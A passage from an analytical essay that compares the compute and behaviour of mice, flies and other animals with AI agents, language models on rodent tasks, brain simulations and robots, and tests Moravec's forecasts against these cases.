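In 2025, Schneider, Canzano and colleagues organized a much larger comparison, a contest at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which they describe in *Mouse vs. AI* (2025). A mouse with its head held still runs on a foam ball that floats on air, in front of three screens. Turning the ball moves the mouse through a virtual landscape of trees, shrubs, grass and moving shadows. The mouse has five seconds to reach a gray object that is about as bright as its surroundings and appears up to 30 degrees to the left or right. The contestants' agents faced the same task, but received the landscape as a grayscale image of 86 by 155 pixels and responded with commands to move and turn.

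The mice trained in stages. They first got water at random intervals with no target in sight, then ran to a target straight ahead, then to targets on either side. The target moved farther away as the mice improved. The organizers counted a mouse as an expert once it succeeded in 70 percent of trials at the full distance of 0.77 meters, which took 14 mice an average of 12.85 sessions. Experts did 200 to 300 trials in about 20 minutes before they had drunk enough and slowed down.

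The contest tested whether agents could cope with changes in what they saw. Contestants could train in the normal landscape and in fog. The organizers then tested each agent in both of these and in three altered versions that they kept secret, with 100 trials in each condition. The score was the average of two numbers:

score = (average success rate + minimum success rate) / 2

The minimum success rate, or MSR, is the success rate in whichever condition the agent handled worst.

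*Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply* (Pham, Dao and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's winning entry, which scored 95.4 percent, from an average of 96.8 and an MSR of 94.0. Unlike the organizers, the paper defines the average as success in the normal landscape and MSR as a "modified success rate" over all the altered ones. The organizers' definitions fit the numbers better. Nearly all the MSR values listed for the team's various designs are whole percentages, as 100 trials in a single condition would give, and most of the averages are multiples of 0.2, as 500 trials would give. If the organizers' definitions apply, the winning agent reached the target in at least 94 of 100 trials in every condition, a stronger result than the paper's wording implies.

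The mice's success rates are harder to pin down. The organizers gave contestants the average rates of three expert mice in each condition, but their paper doesn't list them. It reports only that mice kept "high success rates" in difficult conditions while the simple agents supplied as a starting point often failed. The organizers also wrote on the Mouse vs. AI website that mice often outperform artificial agents when visibility is poor. The clearest number for the mice is the 70 percent they needed to qualify as experts. The winning agent beat that by 24 points in its worst condition, but expert mice may well beat it too, so the agent's real lead could be much smaller.

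### How much the winning agent computes

The winning agent is a small neural network. Two layers of filters shrink the image to a few thousand numbers, and a few ordinary layers turn those into commands. Pham and colleagues list every layer's size, so the multiplications for one image can be added up:

- first filter layer: 8 × 8 × 16 filters × 760 positions ≈ 0.8 million
- second filter layer: 4 × 4 × 16 × 32 × 162 positions ≈ 1.3 million
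- layer that combines the results: 5,184 × 256 ≈ 1.3 million
- remaining layers: about 0.2 million

The total is about 3.6 million multiplications, or 7.3 million FLOP with the additions that follow them. According to the Mouse vs. AI training guide, an agent makes a decision every five steps of the simulation. The simulation runs on Unity, a video-game engine whose default is 50 steps a second, which makes ten decisions a second. The agents' rewards support this figure. An agent loses a point for each action, and one of the team's failed designs sank to about −50 points per trial, which is what 50 decisions in five seconds would cost. The running compute is then:

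7.3e6 FLOP × 10 per second = 7.3e7 FLOP/s

The central estimate of a mouse brain's computing power is about 22,000 times higher than the agent's, and the lowest estimate is about 400 times higher. The agent would run on less computing power than the lowest estimate for a bee.

Only part of the mouse's brain works on the task, and if that part were 1 percent, the ratio would fall to about 220. The mouse also has to balance and run on a rolling ball, while the agent's commands move it exactly as intended. Even after a large correction for these differences, the machine uses far less compute to run than the mouse's brain, as it did in the bee comparison.

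The agent loses its advantage over the mice when we compare how much they practiced. It trained for 1.75 million decisions, which amounts to at least 35,000 trials because no trial can last more than 50 decisions. A mouse became an expert in roughly 3,000 trials, if the mice's training sessions were about as long as the experts' sessions. The table makes this assumption. Its figures for training compute exclude the computation used to draw the landscape.

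| | Mouse | Winning agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trials before expert performance | about 3,000 | at least 35,000 |
| Time spent on the task | about 4 hours | about 49 simulated hours |
| Running compute (FLOP/s) | 1.6e12 (3e10 to 1.2e14) | 7.3e7 |
| Compute during training (FLOP) | 2.5e16 | 1.3e14 |

The figure for the agent's computation during training covers its decisions and three rounds of parameter updates on each image, with each round taking about three times as much computation as a decision. This total is about one two-hundredth of the computation a mouse's brain does during its sessions. The agent used more than ten times as many trials as the mouse but far less computation overall, because each trial took so little.

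This is awkward for the pacing claim. A $1,000 computer in 1999 did about 3e8 FLOP/s, four times what the winning agent needs to run and enough to do its 1.3e14 FLOP of training in about five days. Drawing the landscape for 49 hours of practice would have taken far longer on that machine, and nobody in 1999 had the training method or knew which network to build. Still, computers fast enough to run such a program arrived about 18 years before a $1,000 computer reached the central estimate for a mouse brain, and about 26 years before anyone won this contest. For most of that time, the main things missing were a simulated world to practice in and knowledge of how to train.

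Gaining that knowledge took a lot of computation. Pham and colleagues estimate that they used about 150 hours of graphics-processor time on this half of the contest, compared with six to eight hours to train one network. At a V100's top speed, 150 hours would be 5e19 FLOP, two thousand times what the mouse's brain does during its training. The true figure must be much lower, since most of the time presumably went to drawing scenes and waiting.

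### How robust the agent is

The failures also show how fragile this success is. A network with 24 layers averaged 81 percent but fell to 51 in its worst condition. Training a smaller one on rain, darkness and random patches should have made it more robust, but its score fell from 87.7 percent to 59.8. The team built its winning design from a plain two-layer network, and adding a memory to that network lowered its score from 91.6 to 89.9. The largest gain, from 91.8 to 95.4, came from rescaling the brightness of each image before it reached the network. Pham and colleagues think this worked because many of the visual changes affect overall brightness or contrast, so part of the agent's robustness may come from the team guessing correctly which changes the organizers would make.

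The tests were also harder for the mice, which trained only in the normal landscape before the organizers altered it, while contestants were free to train their agents in fog. The organizers also scored entries on the hidden conditions as they came in, and Pham's team reports such scores for at least eight designs. Choosing the best of eight by these scores makes the winner look somewhat more robust than it would be in a sixth, untried condition. Nobody has published a test of the agent with a different target or in a different landscape.

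Popular Science's *Rats beat AI at recognizing obscured objects* describes an experiment with objects that researchers had altered in various ways, and concludes that rat vision is still more efficient than powerful image-recognition systems. The image classifiers in such tests learned from photographs, whereas the foraging agent learned from the landscape in which the organizers tested it. The two results are compatible if a machine copes well with the changes its designers anticipated but fails easily on others.

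The second part of the contest tested whether the networks process images the way mice do. The organizers had recorded neurons in the visual cortex of mice doing the task. They showed each network the same images and measured how well its internal signals predicted the neurons' activity. The best network, again from Pham's team, had 17.8 million parameters and an average correlation of 0.152, where 1 would be perfect. The much smaller foraging network scored 0.145. Correlations this low mean that the networks do the task without reproducing much of what the mouse's visual cortex does. UCLA researchers found more overlap in a different task, in which pairs of mice coordinated their actions. AI agents trained to cooperate developed similar strategies and similar patterns of internal activity to the mice, according to UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate*.

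### Mice that wait and agents that don't

Animals and artificial agents can have similar success rates but behave very differently. In *Of Mice and Machines* (2025), Han, Espinosa and colleagues had eight thirsty mice cross a hexagonal arena full of obstacles to reach water while a robot hunted them. The robot went to wherever it had last seen the mouse, and otherwise searched areas hidden from its view. If it got within 27.5 centimeters of the mouse, it blew a puff of air at it. The researchers then trained a reinforcement-learning agent, TDMPC-2, in a simulated copy of the arena, with a reward of +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a puff. Like the mice, the agent could locate the robot only when it was in view.

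The mice reached the water uncaught in 86 percent of runs and the agent in about 80 percent. They got there in very different ways:

| | Mice | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without capture | 86% | about 80% |
| Share of the arena visited | 77% | 21.3% |
| Runs that mostly followed a wall | about 70% | 0% |
| Runs with a wait near the entrance | 27.7% | 0% |
| Average length of a run, in steps | 14.04 | 7.09 |

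The agent took the shortest path and often passed close to the robot predator. The mice stayed close to the walls, waited, and looked around obstacles before moving. Some mice seem to have lured the predator toward them before retreating. Mice also avoided the predator consistently after a single puff, while the agent needed several.

Han and colleagues say the agent lacks a self-preservation instinct and risks "death" for marginal gains in efficiency. Another explanation is that it behaved as its reward trained it to. Reinforcement-learning agents usually discount later rewards, so they gain by reaching the goal sooner. Suppose every run ends in either +1 or −1. The mice's 86 percent success rate is then worth 0.72 per run before discounting, and the agent's 80 percent is worth 0.60. The mice took about seven more steps, so the two strategies are worth the same if each extra step reduces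 the reward by about 2.6 percent. With a heavier discount, the agent's faster strategy is better. With a 1 percent discount, a common choice, the mice would have scored higher even by the agent's own standard, and the agent had failed to find the better strategy.

The researchers' repair suggests that the reward matters a great deal. They multiplied by 200 the penalty in the agent's memories of being caught, and they lowered the value of situations where the predicted outcome varied widely between possible actions. After this, 32.4 percent of the agent's runs included a wait, and an average run took 13.89 steps. The overlap between the places it visited and those the mice visited rose from 20.9 to 86.1 percent. None of these changes required a computer closer in power to a mouse's brain. Mice have an innate fear of open spaces and of things that chase them, and the researchers had to write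 a substitute into the agent by hand.

Han and colleagues also put ChatGPT-4 in control of the simulated mouse, giving it an image of the arena and a neutral description of the task. Its output described it as "moving cautiously towards the goal", but its movements showed no apparent strategy. It did dodge the predator once the predator was visible. They ran only a few trials because of the cost, so the test shows a tendency of one model but not a reliable success rate.

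### Language models in the rodent's laboratory

A language model can attempt many tasks without further training, so it is a better candidate for matching an animal's range of abilities than any of the agents above. *CheeseBench* (Bugaud, 2026) tested 13 language models on nine classic rodent experiments. In the Morris water maze, a rodent swims until it finds a hidden platform. In the radial arm maze, it has to collect food from several arms without returning to one it has emptied. Other experiments test whether the animal can learn to press a lever, avoid a shock or remember what it has just seen.

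Bugaud turned each experiment into a small grid of text characters. The model could move forward, turn left or right, or stay put, and it could keep notes of up to 500 characters. It got the same instructions every time, with general advice on pursuing rewards and testing hypotheses but nothing about the goal of each test.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 86.7 percent of trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 both succeeded in 82.2 percent, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best of six models with freely available parameters, in 68.0 percent. An agent that moved at random succeeded in 38.0 percent. Bugaud reports 78.9 percent for rodents, so the best commercial models did better than the animals. These results date from April 2026.

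Bugaud's figure for rodents is the average of nine estimates, one for each test, rather than the result of a rodent experiment with these tests. The estimates range from 70 percent for the radial arm maze to 90 percent for the lever. Bugaud read published learning curves, decided what would count as success in a yes-or-no version of each experiment, and estimated how often trained animals would meet that standard. Most of the original studies measured something else, such as the time or distance an animal needed to find the platform. The 70 percent figure for avoiding a shock comes from rats that had exercised on a treadmill; rats that had not exercised scored about 53 percent. Using the lower figure would reduce the rodent average to 77 percent. Bugaud fairly describes the estimates as order-of-magnitude reference points, which is a reason not to make much of an eight-point lead.

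The scoring also favored the models. Bugaud showed each test in three formats (a map from above, a partial map centered on the agent and a crude first-person view) and counted only the format in which a model did best. Using only the map from above lowers the scores by 5 to 15 points, which would put Claude Opus 4.7 between 72 and 82 percent, a range that includes the rodents' score. The samples were also small, at ten trials per test, so the gap between 86.7 and 78.9 percent is seven trials out of ninety.

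Some of the tests were no longer difficult once they were adapted for the models. In the water maze, a mouse has to swim to a platform it can't see, but the adapted version marks the platform with a visible symbol on the map, and a simple route-finding program that looks for that symbol succeeds every time. The models have also very probably read about these experiments, which many textbooks and papers describe, whereas a rodent has to discover that there is a platform.

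The freely available models' failures in the radial arm maze are harder to dismiss. A model has to remember which arms it has visited over twenty or more steps, and none of the freely available models got above 10 percent. With the same notes and instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded every time and Claude Opus 4.6 in 90 percent of trials. The commercial models did worst on the shock test, where most of them scored between 10 and 40 percent. A freely available Qwen model got 95 percent, and a simple table-based learning program got 100. That program was also nearly perfect on the lever test but failed every maze, so it scored lower overall than the random agent. The language models clearly did well on a wider range of tests than the specialized learners.

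The commercial models also need few trials. They had ten attempts at each test in each format, whereas the rodents in Bugaud's sources trained for 4 to 30 sessions. But much of what the models used must have come from their earlier training on an enormous amount of text. How a model receives the problem also matters. The same Qwen model scored anywhere from 20 to 57 percent, depending on how much history it saw, how many moves it made at a time and how Bugaud worded the instructions.

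The computing bill for breadth is much larger than for the foraging agent. Qwen2.5-VL-7B has 7 billion parameters and does about two operations per parameter for every word fragment it reads or writes. If each request involves about 2,000 fragments, counting the instructions, the recent maps and the notes, it costs:

7e9 × 2 × 2,000 ≈ 2.8e13 FLOP

A mouse's brain does that much computation in about 17 seconds by the central estimate. The model gets up to eight moves from it, or about two seconds of mouse-brain computation per move. Mice in the labyrinth made about 2,000 decisions an hour, one every 1.8 seconds, so a model that scores below the rodents uses roughly as much computation per move as a mouse does. The 72-billion-parameter version, which has about a third as many parameters as a mouse has synapses, uses ten times more computation and did worse, at 58.5 percent. Anthropic and OpenAI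 don't publish the sizes of the models that beat the rodent figure, so outsiders can't calculate their efficiency ratio.

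## Simulated insect and rodent brains

The agents that competed with mice contain nothing that resembles a mouse's brain. Other researchers have tried to copy an animal's brain by simulating its neurons and connections on a computer. If computing power were all that separated a machine from an animal, such a copy should behave like the animal when run on a fast enough computer.

In November 2009 an IBM team led by Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation with 1.6 billion neurons and about 9 trillion synapses, more than a cat has in its cortex. It ran on a supercomputer with a top speed of about 5e14 FLOP/s, more than ten times the roughly 4e13 FLOP/s that so many neurons and synapses need by Carlsmith's central values. The simulation still ran hundreds of times slower than real time, and it did nothing that a cat does. It had no body, and its connections followed general statistics of the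 cortex because nobody had mapped the connections in a cat's cortex. Henry Markram, who led the competing Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, publicly objected that the model was nowhere near a cat's brain because it treated each neuron as a point, without the branches and currents of a real one.

Markram's Blue Brain project modeled each neuron in far more detail, but that didn't produce an animal's behavior either. According to Schons's *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, the project began in 2005, and in 2013 the European Union took up related aims in its Human Brain Project, with roughly €1 billion over a decade. Several of the original goals proved harder to reach than expected, but Blue Brain published partial models of a rat's brain, one with 4.2 million neurons.

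### A mouse cortex on a supercomputer

In 2025 Japanese and American researchers simulated a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses in 86 connected regions (University of Electro-Communications, 2025). The model divides each neuron into several parts to capture some of what happens inside a cell. It ran on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer rated at 4.42e17 FLOP/s, and took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity, according to GeekWire. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute in Seattle, who worked on the model, called this speed impressive because simulations this detailed often run thousands of times slower than real time.

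These figures give an upper limit on the computation for one simulated second:

4.42e17 FLOP/s × 32 seconds ≈ 1.4e19 FLOP

The true number is below this limit, since programs rarely reach a machine's rated speed and this one must have spent much of its time moving data. But the limit is about nine million times the central estimate of 1.6e12 FLOP/s for an entire mouse brain. Divided among the model's neurons, it comes to roughly 1.5e12 FLOP/s per neuron, about the same as the estimate for the whole brain.

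The simulated mouse cortex was a technical feat for neuroscience, but it produced no behavior and did not test whether a computer can do what a mouse does. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* presents the cortex in a resting state and proposes using it to study seizures, brain waves and disease. The model lacks the brainstem and spinal cord, through which a mouse moves its body. Its wiring is partly guesswork, because nobody has traced the connections in more than about a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex. Its 26 billion synapses are less than a third of the 88.7 billion estimated for the mouse neocortex.

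### The fly's wiring as a working model

Modelers of the fruit fly brain can use measured connections instead of guessing them. To map the connections, researchers cut a female fly's brain into slices tens of nanometers thick and photographed them with an electron microscope. Software traced each neuron from slice to slice, and people spent 33 person-years correcting its mistakes. The complete wiring diagram, or connectome, came out in October 2024.

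Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a working model of 127,400 neurons. Every neuron follows the same simple rule, known as leaky integrate-and-fire. With voltages in millivolts and time in milliseconds, it is:

20 × (rate of change of voltage) = −52 − voltage + input

Each simulated neuron's voltage drifts back toward its resting level of −52 unless input pushes it up. An incoming spike changes the input by 0.275 for every synapse between the two neurons, and the change fades within several milliseconds. The change is positive if the sending neuron is excitatory and negative if it is inhibitory, which the modelers determined using software that predicts each neuron's chemical messenger. When the voltage passes −45, the neuron fires and starts again from −52. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses have to deliver a spike at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

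Shiu's team adjusted only one number, the 0.275. They set it so that strong activity in sugar-sensing neurons would produce about 80 percent of the maximum firing in MN9, a neuron that helps extend the fly's feeding tube. Then they switched on other sensory neurons in the model and noted which neurons responded. To check the predictions, they recorded activity in real flies, silenced particular neurons to see whether a response disappeared, and used light to activate neurons that were predicted to trigger a movement. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, 91 percent of the model's 164 predictions were correct. Most were about feeding and grooming the antennae. The model also correctly predicted that a little-understood type of taste neuron inhibits feeding.

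This is the best evidence that a wiring diagram can predict what a brain does. But the circuits for feeding and grooming were already among the fly's best understood, and the team had tuned the model on feeding. Shiu is also one of Zanichelli's co-authors, so their praise is not independent.

Running the model takes little computing power. Suppose a program updates each neuron 10,000 times a second with ten operations. For the 172,433 neurons of a newer model that includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, that makes:

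172,433 × 10,000 × 10 ≈ 1.7e10 FLOP/s

The spikes add about one percent. The total is ten times the central estimate for a fly's brain and about a ninth of the highest estimate. Schons writes that a modern laptop can comfortably run brains of insect size, and *FPGAFly* (2026) describes running a 166,700-neuron fly connectome on a single reprogrammable chip. By the price history given earlier, a $1,000 computer reached 1.7e10 FLOP/s in about 2009, fifteen years before a complete wiring diagram was available to run on it.

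### What the wiring leaves out

Shiu's model leaves out much of the fly's biology. Its neurons are silent until something stimulates them, while many real neurons fire all the time. Two connections with the same number of synapses always have the same strength. Dopamine and serotonin only excite other neurons in the model, though in a real brain they can change how a whole circuit responds. The model doesn't learn and has no body.

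Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, measured the effect of these omissions. They applied Shiu's numbers unchanged to the 172,433-neuron connectome. For each of 15 pathways whose role in real flies is known, they wrote down in advance what should happen when they switched on its first neurons. They also repeated each test on a scrambled network in which each neuron had the same number of connections but different partners.

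Seven pathways passed. For example, sugar activated the feeding neuron, bitter suppressed it, and signals of an approaching object reached the neuron that triggers the fly's escape jump. Two were steering pathways that passed because they drove the legs harder on the side the test counted as correct, but in the simulated body this turns the fly the wrong way. In general, a signal reached its target if the pathway supplied at least about 2 percent of the target's input.

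In the model, the escape neuron could not activate the muscle neuron for the jump, because in a living fly the two also connect through an electrical junction that the wiring diagram doesn't record. When Minnick and colleagues added a substitute by hand, the signal got through. Real flies steer partly by reducing activity in the legs on one side, which the model could not do at first because its network was silent. Once the researchers gave it constant background input, some of the steering neurons began to act in the right direction.

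The model's clearest failure was in smell. In a fly, 5 to 10 percent of the Kenyon cells, the main neurons of the mushroom bodies, respond to an odor. In the model, 68 percent did, and they kept firing after the odor was gone. One cause is a class of neurons that work partly through electrical junctions in the animal, but whose chemical synapses the model treats as fully excitatory. The researchers had to cut that class's output to 15 percent to bring the response into the fly's range. The software that predicts chemical messengers had also misclassified the cell that keeps the response sparse as excitatory, but correcting this error alone was not enough to fix the response.

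### Connecting the fly to a body

In March 2026 the company Eon Systems attracted millions of views with a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to groom itself and ate. The company's chief executive announced the result in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026) and credited it with "91% behavior accuracy". That is the share of Shiu's predictions that were correct, so the figure apparently describes how neurons respond in a model without a body, not how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one.

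Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a much more modest account. Taste or dust in the virtual world activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's model. The model runs for 15 milliseconds. The program then reads a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from brain to body, and translates their activity into instructions such as turn, speed up or groom. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, move the legs, and the movement changes what the fly senses next. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. The virtual fly also has a model of vision, but Eon Systems calls its activity somewhat "decorative" because it barely influences what the fly does.

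Critics objected to the word "uploaded". *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* asks how the model could control a body without a nerve cord, and whether it shows known signs of the fly's working memory, such as its internal compass signal. Carboncopies, a brain emulation organization, called for agreed definitions and tests of success. Eon Systems itself says the demonstration does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover a fly's whole repertoire.

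Minnick and colleagues included the nerve cord and used no trained controllers between the neurons and the body. Twenty simulated flies walked through nine arenas with 32 odor sources behind walls. The flies with the real wiring reached 95 percent of the sources, those with scrambled wiring 18 percent, and those without mushroom bodies 11 percent. The researchers also replayed each fly's leg commands from a slightly rotated starting position with its senses cut off. These flies reached 2 percent of the sources, so repeating a fixed series of movements wasn't enough to succeed.

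The wiring did less of the navigating than the difference between 95 and 18 percent suggests. A rule written by the researchers compares the odor on the left and right and calculates the turn. The brain model only scales that turn, using the balance between neurons that favor approach and neurons that favor avoidance. When the researchers fixed this balance at a high value, flies without mushroom bodies reached every source in the test arena, and flies with scrambled wiring reached 85 percent. The real wiring is therefore needed to produce a strong "approach" signal, while the researchers' rule steers the flies.

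The model could also learn. When the researchers weakened certain mushroom-body synapses during exposure to an odor, much as dopamine does in a living fly, all 20 simulated flies stopped approaching the odor. At first the flies avoided it even if it had been absent during training, because the Kenyon cells were firing anyway. They learned to avoid the odor because of the pairing only after the researchers corrected the smell circuit. *The cyborg fly* (2026), which connects fly connectomes to engineered bodies, found that reflexes survived but coordinated movement needed substitutes for missing parts.

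### Virtual animals trained to move

Some of the most lifelike virtual animals do not use a copy of a real brain. A team led by Roman Vaxenburg built a detailed fly body with 102 joint movements and simulated the air around its wings. They trained an artificial neural network to imitate recordings of real flies, and the virtual fly learned to walk, make rapid turns in flight and follow a winding trench without hitting the walls. In Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*, Vaxenburg describes the network as "like a little brain that controls the fly's movements."

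In 2024, researchers at Harvard and Google DeepMind trained a network to move a simulated rat's body the way real rats had moved. The network's internal activity predicted activity in the rats' motor cortex better than any measure of the movements did. Nobody has done this with a simulation copied from a real brain, and Schons noted in October 2025 that no simulated rodent brain controlled a virtual body.

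Virtual flies can behave like real ones in some ways without copying the fly's wiring. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained virtual flies without external reward or any of that wiring. Every tenth of a second, a network chose one of seven movements, such as a hard left turn or grooming, and a lower-level controller carried it out using steps recorded from real flies. They tried 20 kinds of internal reward, such as curiosity about surprising events. The most lifelike agents came from a method that rewards a network for learning a set of behaviors that are easy to tell apart. Like real flies walking on a ball in the dark, individual agents differed in how strongly they preferred left or right turns. Their internal activity also predicted which way they would turn 8 to 15 seconds later, as activity in one region of the fly's brain does.

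Some models fall between these two approaches, using the fly's wiring and training the rest. Lappalainen and colleagues modeled the fly's visual system with connections taken from connectome data, and trained the neurons' unknown properties on film clips until the network could detect motion. The trained network then reproduced known responses of particular cell types. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) uses the connectome as the layout of a controller that learns to move the body.

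Training makes it hard to credit such results to the wiring. Minnick and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers connected a worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body through a decoder trained to imitate real flies, and the body walked like a fly. A good enough decoder can produce fly behavior from the wrong animal's brain, so a trained model has to outperform versions with scrambled or unrelated wiring before its behavior is evidence about the fly's own wiring.

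### What a copy costs

The table compares the computing power of these systems, scaled to real time, with the brain-compute estimates for the same animals. The figure for Kutscher and colleagues' fly covers only the network layer that stores information about past events and selects the next movement, not visual processing. That layer has 310 inputs and 256 units, and performs about 580,000 multiplications and as many additions ten times a second.

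| System | FLOP/s | Estimate for the animal's brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained virtual fly (Kutscher and colleagues), without vision | 1.2e7 | 1.6e9 (2e7 to 1.5e11) |
| Fly connectome with simple neurons (Minnick and colleagues) | about 1.7e10 | 1.6e9 (2e7 to 1.5e11) |
| Winning agent in the mouse contest | 7.3e7 | 1.6e12 (3e10 to 1.2e14) |
| Whole mouse brain with simple neurons (Zanichelli and colleagues) | about 1e14 | 1.6e12 (3e10 to 1.2e14) |
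| Mouse cortex with detailed neurons, on Fugaku | up to 1.4e19 | 1.6e12 (3e10 to 1.2e14) |

The trained systems need less computing power than the central estimates, while the copies need more. One reason is that the trained systems do much less. The virtual fly chooses among seven movements, while the connectome model includes every circuit a real fly uses, including those for courtship and flight.

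Another reason is that a simulation has to update every part, even those that don't matter at that moment. After a brief pulse of odor, only 6,775 neurons fired in Minnick and colleagues' model, but the program kept updating all 172,433. If you simulated the voltage in each transistor of a pocket calculator, adding two numbers would take an enormous number of operations, but you couldn't use that number to judge how hard addition is.

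Simulated brains also need more computing power because modelers don't know which details of a neuron matter, so cautious ones include many. Schons writes that dividing neurons into compartments and modeling individual synapses easily multiplies the number of parameters by 100 or more, and that a single detailed neuron can have 50,000 parameters. If neuroscientists could show that most of these details make no difference, a simulation of the mouse cortex could run on a small fraction of Fugaku.

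Large simulations are also limited by how fast computers can move data, which FLOP/s figures don't measure. A team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simple neurons, as many as in a human brain, on 14,012 graphics processors. The simulation ran 120 times slower than real time because the processors couldn't exchange data fast enough.

### Why the behavior was missing

The clearest case is the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Even at Carlsmith's highest figure of a million FLOP/s per neuron, simulating them would take only 3e8 FLOP/s, as much as a $1,000 computer could do in 1999. Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986. The best simulated worms wriggle toward a chemical in a virtual world, but Schons describes their behavior as limited and often inaccurate. No model meets the reasonable standard proposed in Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate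 Nematode Brains*, that a simulated worm should keep acting like a real one over time without its errors piling up.

Computers were fast enough to simulate the worm and the fly long before anyone had a model that behaved even roughly like either animal. Researchers didn't know enough about the brains. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* divides the missing knowledge into two parts, a scan of the particular brain's connections and the rules by which neurons compute and change. The fly's connectome supplies most of the first part and little of the second. To learn the rules, researchers need recordings of many neurons at once, and the best recordings that separate individual neurons in an adult fly cover about 1,500, or one percent. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the work by Zanichelli and colleagues, names experimental data as the main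 barrier, rather than hardware or algorithms. Its writers want more funding for such data, but the fly model's modest computing needs support their conclusion.

The mouse case is less clear because both computing power and knowledge of the brain are insufficient. The supercomputer Fugaku could not simulate a detailed mouse cortex in real time, and no one has a wiring diagram of a whole mouse brain to simulate on a faster machine.

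A simulated worm or fly's failure to behave like the animal, even on a fast computer, shows that copying a brain requires information nobody has collected yet. This is not evidence against networks that learn, because a trained network can find its own way of doing the job. Vaxenburg's team could train theirs without knowing how strong a fly's synapses are. The training required recordings of flies in motion, a good simulation of the body and enough computing power, which did become cheaper every year.

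## Robots and drones with insect-scale and rodent-scale computers

Moravec's forecasts were about robots that would do paid work, so machines in factories, homes and the air are a more direct test of them than mazes or simulated flies. His own company, Seegrid, was an early case. In his 2004 memoir, he wrote that the self-steering vehicles it was building ran on about a billion operations a second (1,000 MIPS), which by his figures was the brainpower of a guppy.

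### Seegrid's warehouse vehicles

The vehicles, called tuggers, pull loads through warehouses and factories. A person walks a tugger along a route once, and it then repeats the route without guide wires or markers. By 2008 the tuggers had processors of about 5,000 MIPS. Moravec explained that year that the program takes images from stereo cameras about once a second, picks out a few thousand distinctive patches, estimates each one's position in three dimensions, and compares them with maps stored during the walk. Because it uses so many patches together, it still works when objects have moved or the lighting has changed.

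"Guppy" is a loose label for 5,000 MIPS. Moravec rated a guppy at 1,000 MIPS in 1999 and at 10,000 in 2008, and scaling by volume gives about 6,700 for its 0.1-gram brain. By Carlsmith's central estimates, 5,000 MIPS lies between a fly and a bee. Repeating a route is also much easier than what a guppy does, since a fish has to find food and escape predators without being shown the way. It is closer to an ant following a scent trail.

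Moravec's standard for a commercial robot was six months of work without a serious problem. Customers had rejected robots that ran flawlessly for a month and then wedged themselves in corners or fell down stairs. Seegrid had sold a dozen tuggers by late 2007. In February 2024 it reported more than 2,000 vehicles at over 200 sites and 13 million miles driven (Seegrid 2024). By May 2026 its vehicles had driven 20 million miles without a recordable safety incident, according to Robotics and Automation News (2026).

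These are company figures, and they count injuries, while Moravec's standard measures how often a vehicle gets stuck and needs a person. The mileage is also modest, since seven million miles in 27 months across 2,000 vehicles is about four miles a day for each. Still, thousands of machines in working factories are better evidence than a laboratory demonstration, and they show that lizard-level computing or less is enough for this one job. Seegrid says its newer vehicles also use laser scanners, so their record doesn't show what cameras alone can do.

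### The lizard that was due in 2010

Moravec expected the lizardlike robot of 2010 to be as big as a person and to vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. The same robot could be programmed to do "almost any simple chore". Computers improved as fast as he had expected, and by 2010 a $1,000 machine had a higher rating than a lizard.

The robots did not match the animals. The best-known home robot in 2010 was the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner that cost $200 when Moravec praised its sales in Communications of the ACM in 2003. In 2008 he called it a "simple beast" that moved at random and got trapped in clutter. A rival company, Neato, began selling a vacuum that mapped rooms with a laser in 2010. Factories could buy tuggers and hospitals could buy delivery carts, but no shop sold a robot that did all of these jobs. Laboratories had more impressive machines. *Robots are narrowing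 the gap with humans* (Boyd, 2009) lists robots that peeled bananas, played the violin and steered cars through city traffic, but each had only one skill.

Some of what Moravec expected now exists. In 1999 he imagined a small vacuum that would learn its way around a home, recharge itself and empty its own dust, and such vacuums are now common. Robots also move goods in warehouses. Amazon deployed its millionth warehouse robot in 2025, though many of these robots work on floors that the company has marked and closed to people. Robots have made the least progress on dusting and taking out the garbage. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 person-sized home robot, and planned to have staff operate it remotely for chores it had not learned.

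The 2010 prediction was therefore wrong by at least 15 years. Moravec's later date for the reptile, 2020, also passed without the prediction coming true. He was right that machines would vacuum floors and carry packages, but each machine does one job, and he forecast one that could do many.

### Drones the size of insects

Flight is a harder test for small computers, because a tiny flier falls within a fraction of a second if its control program is too slow. *Controlled Flight of an Insect-Scale Flapping-Wing Robot* (Hsiao, Kieu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot from MIT that weighs 1.29 grams and beats its wings 330 times a second. It carries a motion sensor, a laser that measures height, a small sensor that tracks how the ground moves past, and a microcontroller. The control program updates 480 times a second and uses less than a quarter of one processor core. The core runs at up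 to 150 million cycles a second, so the program needs at most about 40 MIPS. That is between two of Moravec's ratings for insects, 10 and 100 MIPS, and is a fortieth of Carlsmith's central estimate for a fruit fly.

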